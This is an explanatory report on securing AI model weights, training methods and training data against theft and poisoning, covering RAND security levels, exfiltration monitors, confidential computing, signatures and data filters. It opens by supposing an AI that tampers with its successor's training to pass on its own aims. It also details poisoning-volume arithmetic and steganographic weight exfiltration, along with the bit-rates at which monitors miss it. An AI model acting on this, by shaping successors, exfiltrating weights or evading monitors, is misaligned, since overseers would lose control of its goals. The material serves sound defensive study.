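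An AI system with aims of its own might also prefer alteration to theft. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that it could tamper with its successor's training so that the new model inherited those aims. They think current models probably cannot do this. OpenAI's systems showed some of the necessary skills when they broke into Hugging Face, although controlling what a new model learns would take much more than breaking into a company.

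An attacker who would gain more from altering data than from stealing it still has to consider that the alteration is more likely to fail. Suppose an intruder is already inside a developer's network. To profit from theft, the intruder has to get the files out and use them. Poisoned training data has to pass the filters, survive later training, escape detection in the developer's tests and affect the people the attacker is targeting. If each step has an even chance of success, the theft succeeds 25 percent of the time and the alteration about 6 percent, so the alteration would have to be worth more than four times as much to be the better choice.

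These odds are invented, and an attacker who swaps the whole model can skip several of the steps. But the extra steps help explain why theft can remain the usual choice even as alteration becomes more rewarding. Theft is probably still worth more to most criminals and commercial rivals. If alteration worked reliably, it could already be worth more to a state preparing for conflict or an executive seeking power.

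### Stealing in order to alter

An attacker can also do both, and stolen information makes an alteration more likely to work. The makers of Fast16 seem to have done this. Symantec found that it contained separate instructions for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and that its makers apparently added support for an older version after a newer one. They may have been following engineers who went back to the older version when their results looked wrong. Thakur told Zetter that the attackers may have been receiving continuing intelligence about which version the engineers were using, in which case the sabotage depended on spying.

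For someone who wants to poison a model's training data, the most useful thing to steal may be the code that filters that data. Suppose an outsider needs to get 250 poisoned documents, the number that worked for Souly and colleagues, through a filter that rejects 99 percent of such documents. The outsider would have to place 25,000 documents where the developer will collect them. With a stolen copy of the filter, the outsider could test and rewrite the documents in private until, say, 90 percent of them passed. About 280 documents would then be enough, and publishing so few is much less likely to attract attention.

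A stolen data filter is useful only until the developer changes it. A developer that discovers the theft can write new rules and recheck any data that the old ones let through.

Some poisoning methods may work even if the attacker has never seen the developer's filter. Banerjee and Aarne describe a test of one attack, Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the poisoning worked and what behaviour it produced. If such methods work against large developers' filters, an attacker gains little by studying those filters first.

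Stolen weights could be more useful in that case. Data that secretly passes on a preference, like the number lists from the owl-loving model, works only on models that share the same base. Outsiders normally lack the copy of a closed developer's model that they would need to produce such data. Someone who stole the weights could train the copy to have a hidden preference, then use it to write harmless-looking examples. The attacker would still need the developer to train on those examples, which would probably take an insider or a second break-in.

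## Protecting weights, algorithms and training data from theft

Stolen weights and data filters can help an attacker corrupt a model later, so preventing theft also gives some protection against alteration. Weights are the easiest of the three to guard, because a developer can keep them on a few machines and monitor how much data leaves them. The developer cannot do this with a training method that hundreds of employees know, or with data that a supplier has already copied.

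### Five security levels for weights

RAND matched its five grades of attacker with five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, should usually stop attackers up to grade OC3. Each level includes the measures of all the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access lists, multifactor login, basic encryption, regular software updates |
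| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, tracking of every copy, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | No direct reading of the weights through ordinary systems, two-person approval of sensitive code, background checks |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | Physically separate machines, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
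| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or sealed special-purpose devices, supervised access for everyone |

SL2 gives little protection against insiders, because an employee who can read the weights file can also copy it. At SL3, most staff can use the weights only through software that lets them run or train the model without reading the weights themselves. Such software is hard to write securely. If it includes a function that returns a single weight, a program can call that function repeatedly until it has all of them.

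SL3 also limits how many people have the riskier kinds of access. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 should be able to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 should be able to make full copies. Some of the experts it interviewed thought the weights could not be secure unless only the low tens of people had access, while others thought a limit that low was unnecessary or unworkable.

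SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. A layer counts as independent only if it should hold even when all the others have failed. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through two is 1 percent, and through four, 0.01 percent. In practice, layers often share a weakness. If one administrator can switch off all four layers and the attacker has a 5 percent chance of bribing that person, the overall chance of getting through is at least 5 percent.

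RAND based the levels on expert judgement, not on tests of how many attacks systems at each level withstood. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A developer that claims SL4 is therefore saying which measures it has taken, but whether they would stop an intelligence agency is still a matter of opinion. A single gap can also make the other measures useless, since a thief who finds a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server does not need to attack the well-protected one.

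### A specification for SL3

The 2024 report offered benchmarks and was explicitly not a complete standard. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, set out 262 security controls for reaching SL3, adapted from a NIST catalogue that many organisations already use. The controls address 31 highly feasible methods of attack. RAND designed them so that a developer could phase them in over six to 12 months.

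That is five to ten controls a week, although a company with good basic security will already have many of them. The timetable is an estimate, but it means a developer cannot safely wait until a model turns out to be dangerous before starting work. If free models trail the best closed ones by about four months, a thief could steal the weights and benefit from most of that lead before the last controls were in place.

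Developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to judge which level they have reached. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a May 2025 talk on protecting data centres and weights, that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists from AI companies, government and the data-centre industry, so she was better placed to know than most. But she called this her own estimate, and it is now well over a year old. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies' security still does not match the abilities of the most advanced models they run internally.

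### What SL5 would demand

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It described two ways of storing weights at that level. In one, they stay on a network with no outside connections, and several people must approve anything that leaves. In the other, they stay inside sealed devices that can run or adjust the model but cannot output its weights. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites already protect their most important cryptographic keys in a similar way. But a leading model is far larger than a key and would need many such devices exchanging data at high speed. RAND knew of no such system in existence.

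*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026, describes the isolated network in more detail. The network could include several sites but would have no connection to the internet. The most sensitive models would be kept in "weight enclaves", each of which would occupy a single building and run only code that the developer had tested and signed. Researchers elsewhere on the network could send requests to the models, but hardware would limit how much data came back.

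Anyone entering the secure areas without an escort would need to pass the highest of five grades of vetting and work with a second person present. Phones, cameras and all wireless equipment would stay outside. The buildings would have shielding to block the faint signals that computers give off, and machines holding the most sensitive weights would sit in shielded racks.

These rules would make some current practices difficult or impossible. A company that trains one model at several sites has to move large amounts of data between them, but the draft allows transfers above the limit only on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of exchanging training updates on such media once a day. A model on the isolated network also could not serve the public directly, though they expect this to matter less once a developer earns more from using its best model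 for research than from selling access to it.

The aim is to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could then switch to it within six months. Preparations have to start years earlier because they include constructing secure buildings and persuading chipmakers to add security features to future designs. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but this does not commit either company to adopting it. It is unclear whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that ordinary US security clearances are too slow for the industry, which employs many foreign researchers in positions that would otherwise be hard to fill.

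### Limiting how fast data can leave

Weights are large, so a developer can make them slow to steal by limiting the data that leaves the machines holding them. If a model takes up S bytes and the connection carries r bytes a second, copying it takes

t = S / r.

A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte. Copying it out over a connection limited to one megabyte a second takes about 11.6 days. At ten kilobytes a second, it takes more than three years. If the hardware enforces the limit, for example through a cable that cannot carry more, the theft is slow even if nobody notices it.

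A thief may not need the whole file. Models still work fairly well when each weight is rounded to four bits, which would halve the size of this file and cut the transfer time from 11.6 days to 5.8. Part of a model may also be useful on its own. RAND therefore recommends assuming that the effective size is no more than a tenth of the real one. At one megabyte a second, a tenth of this file would take about 28 hours to steal.

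At SL4, RAND suggests limiting total traffic across all outgoing connections to about 5 percent of the size of the weights each year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. Copying the whole model would take 20 years, and copying a tenth would take two. By then the model would probably have little commercial value.

Limits on individual accounts offer less protection when an intruder controls many accounts. One of the SL3 options gives each approved researcher one gigabyte of output a month, with up to 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to steal a one-terabyte model, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could steal it in 20 months, or a tenth of it in two months. The developer therefore also needs to limit total output and detect when many accounts start using their full quotas.

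The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. How disruptive a limit is depends largely on what the computers are used for. Those that train a model may have little reason to send data outside, so a strict limit would disrupt their work little. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind for the systems holding its weights.

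A popular chatbot is different because it has to send out a lot of data. Suppose a service based on the one-terabyte model sends customers a terabyte a day, or 500 million answers averaging two kilobytes each. The 5 percent rule would allow only about 137 megabytes a day, so the service would have to cut its output by a factor of 7,300. Without that cut, an intruder who could replace all the answers with pieces of the weights could steal the whole model in a day without increasing traffic.

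### Checking the answers themselves

A careful intruder would hide the weights in normal-looking answers, because customers would notice pieces of a weights file and a simple filter would detect them. When a model could equally well write "big" or "large", the intruder can choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice with an ordinary customer account collects the answers and reconstructs the weights. Hiding a message in harmless-looking material is called steganography.

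Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed catching this by repeating some of the model's work on a separate, trusted computer. The method relies on the fact that a model's random choices are not truly random. In one common method, the software chooses the token i with the largest value of

lᵢ / T + gᵢ.

Here lᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is a setting that controls how varied the answers are, and gᵢ is a number that the software generates from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can work out which token should come next. If the server sent "large" when the calculation gives "big", something has gone wrong. The check takes less computing time than producing the answer, because a model can process a finished text all at once but must write a new one token by token.

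However, mismatches often have an innocent cause. Chips round their calculations in slightly different ways, and a tiny difference can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. Rinberg and colleagues therefore measured how plausibly rounding could explain each mismatch. An intruder can still hide information in the plausible mismatches, but these are rare.

They tested the method on open models of between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it reduced the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the normal traffic, so a theft that would have taken about a day would take more than 200 days. The false-alarm rate is less certain, since it is given as below 1 percent in the paper's abstract and 0.01 percent in its introduction. A service that produces billions of tokens a day would have tens of millions of false alarms at 1 percent and hundreds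 of thousands at 0.01 percent.

If free models remain about four months behind, they would probably overtake the stolen model before a 200-day theft was complete. The margin is smaller if the thief rounds the weights to four bits, which cuts the theft to about 100 days. The method also assumes that the intruder controls the server but has not altered the model. It would not detect a model whose normal behaviour was to reveal its own weights.

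A patient thief might send so little in each answer that no single mismatch looks suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, dealt with this by adding up weak evidence over many answers. Their monitor starts with a score of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q).

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ controls how strongly each answer affects the score. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. If 10 percent of honest answers are suspicious, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so honest traffic does not tend to raise the score.

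The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. By a theorem in probability, the chance that honest traffic ever pushes such a score that high is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring continues. Including the chance that q is too low, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1 percent. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and equipment remain like those used to estimate q. The full version averages seven scores, each with a different definition of "suspicious".

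Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each test. If the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor detected every stream, typically after six to 14 answers, and it never raised an alarm on honest traffic. An attacker who knew the seed could alter only the tokens that were almost tied, where honest mismatches are common. Against this attacker, the monitor detected every attack that hid 0.026 bits per token with Qwen3-32B, but none that hid 0.030 with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

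At 0.030 bits per token, stealing a terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day would need about 260 days, during which longer monitoring might catch the thief. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or a few long answers, and a short description of a training method would take perhaps half a million. Such checks may make stealing a whole model impractical but fail to protect small secrets on the same machine.

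Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. In the later one, an alarm triggered by any single token that the earlier method rated "dangerous" missed every attacker who did not know the seed and flagged all the honest streams. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to turn their ratings into an alarm, so this result is evidence against one use of their method more than against the method itself.

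### Encrypting weights while a chip uses them

A developer can encrypt weights on a disk or during a transfer, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Anyone who controls the computer's operating system can then read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping data encrypted in memory while it is in use, where only a protected part of the chip can decrypt it.

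The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which the chip uses to prove its identity and sign a statement of which code is running. The developer sends the weights only after checking this statement, and encrypts them so that only that chip can decrypt them. The approved code decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only its answers. Someone who takes over the rest of the computer should find only encrypted data.

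RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, although it was not ready for routine use on AI chips in 2024. It works only if the decryption key stays inside the protected part and the chip refuses all code that the developer has not checked and signed. Thiergart and colleagues note that even then, a thief may be able to combine several permitted operations, each harmless on its own, into a sequence that copies the data out.

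Physical attacks are harder to prevent. Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to tap the connections between chips or probe a running chip. Encrypting the connections helps against tapping, but the processor has to work with unencrypted numbers, and an AI chip's own memory may also hold them unencrypted. RAND wrote in 2024 that confidential computing on graphics processors did not protect against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues report that in 2026 commercial products still excluded these attacks from the threats they cover. They add that some of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor in the same computer, which gives an attacker another target.

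Confidential computing is therefore much better at stopping a remote hacker than a bribed technician in the data centre. A developer that rents its computers has to rely on the provider's guards and locks to prevent physical tampering. SL5 calls for chips in tamper-resistant enclosures, perhaps with a mechanism that erases the data if someone tries to open the enclosure.

### Keeping algorithms in compartments

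The main defence for algorithmic insights is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secret work into parts and letting each person know only the parts they need. This reduces how much any one person can reveal, though it cannot stop people from revealing what they know. Bandwidth limits and encrypted chips do little to protect a training method that an engineer can explain in conversation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to match the same grades of attacker. Each level builds on the levels for weights and adds further restrictions.

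| Level | How the developer divides information | Examples of other measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No special division | Private copies of AI tools for internal tests, software that detects intruders |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it | Security training, careful procedures when staff leave |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people | No personal devices for research, monitoring for unusual behaviour, labels on sensitive documents |
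| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment | Restrictions on travel and remote work, two people present for the most sensitive material |
| ISL5 | Nobody belongs to more than one top compartment | No remote work, separate suppliers for different compartments, living quarters on site |

A company can choose different levels for different assets. It might protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at ISL2 if it thought thieves were more likely to go after the weights. That could be sensible, since the company can apply strict rules to a few servers without changing most employees' work, whereas strict rules for insights affect almost everyone who does research.

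Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers who all know its 20 important secrets. Splitting them into 20 compartments of 50, each with one secret, reduces what one disloyal employee can reveal from 20 secrets to one. But it also cuts the number of pairs of colleagues who can discuss their secret work freely by 95 percent, from 499,500 to 24,500. Many of the separated pairs would never have talked anyway, but the company cannot know in advance which conversations would have produced a new idea or saved someone from repeating a failed experiment.

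Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the ISL5 ban on anyone belonging to two top compartments especially difficult, because a large part of AI research is combining ideas from different areas. Whoever decides how a new network design should fit with a new training method has to know about both. Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalisation usual in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that the highest levels were necessary against the strongest attackers and very costly, but disagreed on whether any particular company's secrets were worth the cost.

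Compartments also protect some secrets much better than others. A complete training system is too large for one person to know in detail, so dividing it up can keep most of it from a spy. But a technique that can be described in a few sentences fits entirely within one compartment, and everyone with access to that compartment can reveal it. The company's main defense is to keep that compartment small.

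A coding assistant that can read every project removes the separation between projects, and if a model is trained on the company's secret work, its output to customers may reveal that work. ISL2 therefore restricts the use of secret methods as training data, and ISL4 forbids coding assistants that run on outside computers. The ISL4 rule could be one of the more expensive requirements for companies whose engineers rely on such assistants.

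A developer can also try to find out who is leaking. In a "canary trap", it gives different people slightly different versions of a secret, so that the leaked version points to its source. With ten details that can each take two forms, it can make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions. The trap works less well if two suspects compare their versions, or if the leaker passes on only the general idea. It also gives researchers false information, so the differences must not spoil their work.

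### Limiting access to training data

A developer may share training data with the companies that collect it, the experts who write it and the contractors who check it. At SL3, RAND requires any supplier with access to sensitive material to have security as good as the developer's own. This could be a heavy burden for a small data company, but the developer can reduce it by sharing less. For example, a doctor who writes medical questions does not need to see other doctors' questions, and a contractor who checks answers can work in the developer's own system without downloading any files.

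Contracts can require suppliers to delete their copies after delivery and to impose the same rules on their subcontractors. Deletion is hard to verify because a supplier can't prove that no other copy exists. A developer with especially valuable data may do better to have people create it on the developer's own machines. Splitting a project among several suppliers limits what a thief can get from any one of them, though it gives thieves more companies to attack.

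Developers can protect training data internally in much the same way as other secrets. Only staff who work on a dataset should have access to it, and the system should record who copies what. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list copies that expire automatically and software that blocks sensitive files from leaving the network. They propose these measures for protecting insights, but most would work for training data too.

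None of this helps once the model itself has memorised the data, because a customer may then be able to extract passages through ordinary questions. Differential privacy addresses that problem by limiting how much any single record can affect the finished model. Let M be a training process that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in only one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

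P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. When ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so an attacker who studies the model can learn almost nothing about whether the record was included. When ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7. When ε is 8, it is nearly 3,000, which is a weak guarantee on its own.

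A developer can limit how much a model learns from any single training example. Each example normally pushes the model's weights in some direction. The developer limits the size of each push, adds up the pushes from a batch of examples and then adds random noise to the total. The noise hides a detail found in only one example, but a pattern found in thousands still stands out.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy, mainly for rare information. To publish the number of patients with some condition with ε set to 0.1, a hospital can add random noise with a typical size of about 14. That error is barely noticeable if the true number is 10,000, but it makes the published figure nearly useless if the true number is 20. Similarly, a language model trained with differential privacy learns common grammar more easily than the symptoms of an unusual disease. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter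 model trained in this way, and reported that it performed roughly as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

Repeated text weakens the differential privacy guarantee. If a passage appears in k records, their combined effect on the probability of any output is limited to a factor of e^(kε) when δ is zero. With ε at 1, ten copies raise that limit from about 2.7 to about 22,000. Models are also most likely to memorise repeated passages, so a developer has to remove duplicates before training or treat all the copies as one record.

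Differential privacy is well suited to protecting a patient whose notes are in the training data, but less so to protecting a developer's investment in data. A company that pays experts to write 10,000 solved problems wants the model to learn the general skill they demonstrate, and a competitor can still copy that skill through distillation. Differential privacy also does not protect the original files, which a thief can copy regardless of how the model is trained.

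### What developers promise and what the law requires

Several leading developers have published policies that promise stronger security as their models become more dangerous. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it said they were aimed mainly at non-state attackers. These statements are useful because they name a security level or a type of attacker, but the companies that wrote them can change them.

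California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, makes some of these promises enforceable. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they use cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. But the law does not set a minimum level of security. A company that promises SL4 and reaches only SL3 may violate it, while a company with weaker security may comply because it promised less. This could encourage developers to promise less. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on large developers describing their protections.

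European rules go somewhat further. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models and the physical systems they run on. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those who follow it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who are not working for a state. SL3 is meant to stop a similar group, but developers do not have to adopt RAND's list of controls.

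The California provision covers weights but does not mention training methods or data. Developers have to rely mainly on trade-secret law to protect those. That law requires owners to take reasonable precautions, so good security both makes theft harder and strengthens a company's case in court if a theft happens anyway.

According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the policy research institute IAPS, leading companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them. Tightening security only on the day of release would therefore be too late. Outsiders may not know during those weeks that the model exists. IAPS proposes a common format for reporting the risks of internal use that would serve California, New York and the EU.

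Outsiders cannot tell from published policies whether the protections work. In a separate report on compliance, RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards, as possible examples for AI. Tests by outsiders would be more informative than document checks. At SL4, RAND recommends placing a program beside the weights that continually tries to send data out, and employing a team to try the same. A developer could let an independent evaluator run such tests and report how often the attempts succeeded, without publishing details that would help a thief.

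## Protecting data and models from alteration

Keeping intruders out of a developer's systems does little to stop an employee who has permission to edit the data, or to protect against poisoned web pages that the developer collects itself. Developers therefore also need ways to detect changes, mainly hashes and digital signatures. These are very good at detecting changes made after a file is signed, but they cannot detect earlier ones.

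### How a hash reveals a one-bit change

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, its hash. With SHA-256, a common choice, the hash is always 256 bits long, whether the file holds one sentence or a terabyte of weights. The function works as follows:

- It divides the file into blocks of 512 bits and starts with a fixed 256-bit number, the "state".
- It mixes the first block into the state through 64 rounds of adding, shifting and combining bits.
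- It mixes each of the remaining blocks into the state in the same way. The final state is the hash.

If an attacker flips one bit in one weight, the block containing that bit produces a different state, and the hash function mixes all the later blocks into that state. Each of the hash's 256 bits then has about an even chance of changing, so the new hash differs from the old one in about 128 places. The hash does not show where the change was, or how big it was, because a completely different model would also change about 128 bits.

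An attacker who wanted to alter the file without changing its hash would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ versions, which would take more than 10⁵¹ years at a billion billion attempts a second.

### How a signature ties a file to its publisher

A hash can help someone detect alteration only if they have a trustworthy copy of the correct hash. If a website provides both a model and its hash, an intruder who controls the site can replace both.

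Digital signatures solve most of this problem. The publisher creates two linked keys, keeps one private and gives the other to everyone. In RSA, a classic method, the public key is a pair of numbers, n and e, and the private key is a number d. For a file with hash h, the publisher calculates the signature

s = hᵈ mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone can then check that

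sᵉ mod n = h,

because the publisher chose d so that the second calculation undoes the first.

As a toy example, let n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and suppose the file's hash is 5. The signature is the remainder when 5⁷ (78,125) is divided by 33, which is 14. To check it, a user divides 14³ (2,744) by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the file's hash. If someone alters the file so that its hash becomes 6, the check fails, and the attacker cannot work out a valid signature for 6 without knowing d.

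Anyone can find d in this example by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real values of n have more than 600 digits, and nobody knows how to split them with an ordinary computer. A large enough quantum computer could do it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA and five other agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, therefore recommends newer signature methods designed to resist quantum computers.

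The user still has to know that the public key belongs to the publisher. In *Best practices for signature verifcation*, a mailing-list discussion, Josefsson (2026) calls this a continuing problem for PGP, an older signing system, and suggests that its competitors have given up on solving it. Sigstore, a newer system, lets publishers prove who they are by logging in to an existing account. It then issues a short-lived certificate and records the signature in a public log. A thief therefore has little time to use a stolen key, but someone who takes over the publisher's account can still sign files in the publisher's name. The publisher can find such signatures by checking the log. The log is a central point of failure, but Josefsson does not consider this a major problem because outsiders monitor it.

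Models need a further step because they consist of many files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition, recommends listing the hash of each file in a manifest and signing the manifest. The user's software then accepts the model only if the signature is valid and the recalculated hashes all match the manifest. Hashing the files separately also saves time because a computer can process several at once. Hashing one terabyte at two gigabytes a second takes more than eight minutes.

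### Following a model from dataset to service

| Stage | Check | What it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Compare each item with the hash its curator recorded | A page that has changed since the curator chose it |
| Storing data | Sign the dataset on arrival and sign every revision | Edits that nobody has authorised |
| Starting a training run | Verify the stored data again | Tampering since the last signed revision |
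| Training | Hash and sign each checkpoint, or saved copy of the model | A checkpoint that someone has replaced |
| Finishing training | Sign the weights immediately | Tampering before publication |
| Publishing | Verify that signature, then sign the release | A swap by an insider |
| Installing | Verify after downloading and again before loading | An altered copy |
| Running | Regularly compare the model in use with the approved hash | A swapped model |

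The cheapest attacks take place when developers collect data. Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses, some of them on domains that have expired. Anyone who buys such a domain can change what the next developer downloads. The NSA says effective poisoning of this kind often costs roughly $1,000, and as little as $60 for some datasets. Hashes stop the attack, because the downloader can discard any file that no longer matches its original hash. But this also discards files that changed for innocent reasons, so the usable dataset shrinks over time.

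Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times, so someone can make a bad edit just before a snapshot and get it included before anyone corrects it. Hashes do not help because the edit is already in the published snapshot. The NSA cites an estimate that an attacker could poison up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way. It advises taking the pages in random order, or holding back new edits until someone has reviewed them. Pages collected straight from the open web have no trusted original to compare with. One option is to use an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites.

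If the stored data fails its check at the start of a training run, the NSA advises stopping the run and auditing the whole database. This is expensive if thousands of chips sit idle, but probably much cheaper than finding the problem after the run.

Training is the hardest stage to check, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne think making training exactly repeatable would help. An auditor could then start from one checkpoint, repeat the recorded steps and see whether the result had the same hash as the next checkpoint. Training runs are not normally repeatable to the last bit, and each check would take as much computation as the training it repeated. If an attacker had altered one of 100 segments of a training run and the auditor repeated five, the chance of finding the alteration would be only 5 percent.

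CoSAI wants developers to sign weights as soon as training ends, because an insider could otherwise alter them before publication. Once the model is running, a check of the files on disk could miss a change in the computer's memory, so Banerjee and Aarne would ideally use a hardware-enforced check. They would also verify the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model, because an attacker could hide a backdoor's trigger there.

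### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed a file since it was signed, but not that the file was clean at that point. If someone had already poisoned the training data, the developer would be signing a model affected by it.

This happened with ordinary software in the SolarWinds attack of 2020. Intruders inserted malicious code while the company was building its product, and the company then signed the product and sent it to thousands of customers. CoSAI cites SolarWinds as an example of a leaked signing key, but the attackers didn't need the key, because the company itself signed their code. A signature lets users verify that a model is the one somebody signed in the developers' name, so Google (2025) goes slightly too far when it says that users can verify that the model is exactly the one its developers created.

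Signatures are most useful against altered copies of open models. A copy with a hidden backdoor will not match the original developer's signature, even if the attacker changed only one weight. But anyone can publish a modified model under their own name and sign it. The signature then proves who modified the model, and the user has to decide whether to trust that person.

CoSAI also wants producers to sign statements about how they made a model, what data they used or how it scored on a test. The signature proves who made the statement, not that the statement is true. CoSAI expects users to stop trusting a producer who has lied, but they can do so only after someone discovers the lie. CoSAI's claim that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" is hard to believe, because if a developer carelessly trained a model on poisoned data, its signature would prove that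 the model was its own.

In an October 2026 paper on open-weight models, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise businesses to "establish provenance before behavior", according to Help Net Security. A business should first use the model's signature to confirm that it has the original file, and only then test how the model behaves. They reason that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". This is good advice, because tests of an original model are little use to a business that installs an altered copy. If a model has no signature, they say the business should record its integrity as an open risk, which makes the risk visible but does not reduce it.

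### Other defences against alteration

| Defence | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of where data came from | Data from a source that later proves bad | Poison from a source still considered good | Storage and staff time |
| Approval by two people | A lone insider or one stolen account | Two people working together, a careless approver, or an executive who overrides the rule | Delay |
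| Tamper-evident logs | Attempts to rewrite the record later | Entries that were false from the start | Storing copies where the attacker cannot reach them |
| Data filters | Known or obvious kinds of poison | Poison that looks harmless | Good data that the filter rejects |
| Comparison with checkpoints | Swapped files and sudden damage | Poison that was there before the first checkpoint | Storing many large files |
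| Running the training data through the finished model | Triggers that appear in the data | Triggers that do not, and behaviour nobody looks for | A large amount of computing |

A tamper-evident log uses hashes to link its entries. Each new hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

If someone changes the fifth entry in the log, the fifth hash changes, and so does every later one. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can see that the log was changed. An attacker who controls every copy of that hash can rewrite the whole log without being detected, so someone outside the company should keep a copy.

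Banerjee and Aarne would record the address and collection time of each web page. They would also record which model wrote any AI-generated text, because a model can pass on hidden preferences to another model with the same base through harmless-looking data. They would like a full record of every training step but acknowledge that storing it may be impractical. Saving a one-terabyte copy of the weights at each of 100,000 steps, for example, would take 100,000 terabytes, while saving only the hashes would take about three megabytes. But hashes cannot restore a clean model or show what someone changed, so a developer also needs some full checkpoints.

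### How much a data filter helps

Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate a filter would have to be to stop data poisoning. They imagine a model with five trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of training data, and assume that 250 poisoned documents would be enough to plant a backdoor. If the filter catches 99.9 percent of poisoned documents, the attacker needs to submit 1,000 times as many, which they estimate at about 287 million tokens, or only 0.00029 percent of the dataset. They conclude that even an extraordinarily accurate filter would let through enough poisoned documents to plant a backdoor.

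This makes filters seem less useful than they are, because the attacker would have to publish 250,000 documents without anyone noticing. But a filter's accuracy is an average, and documents written in the same way tend to pass or fail together, so an attacker who finds one style that gets through may not need many attempts.

The filter's mistakes on clean text may be the bigger problem. If it wrongly rejects 1 percent of clean text, the developer loses a trillion tokens. Only about one in 3,500 rejected tokens would then be poison, so staff would be unlikely to discover the attack by reading what the filter removed.

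The NSA calls filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor". It also suggests adding more clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. That advice looks weaker now, because Souly and colleagues reported five months later that extra clean data did little to stop their attacks.

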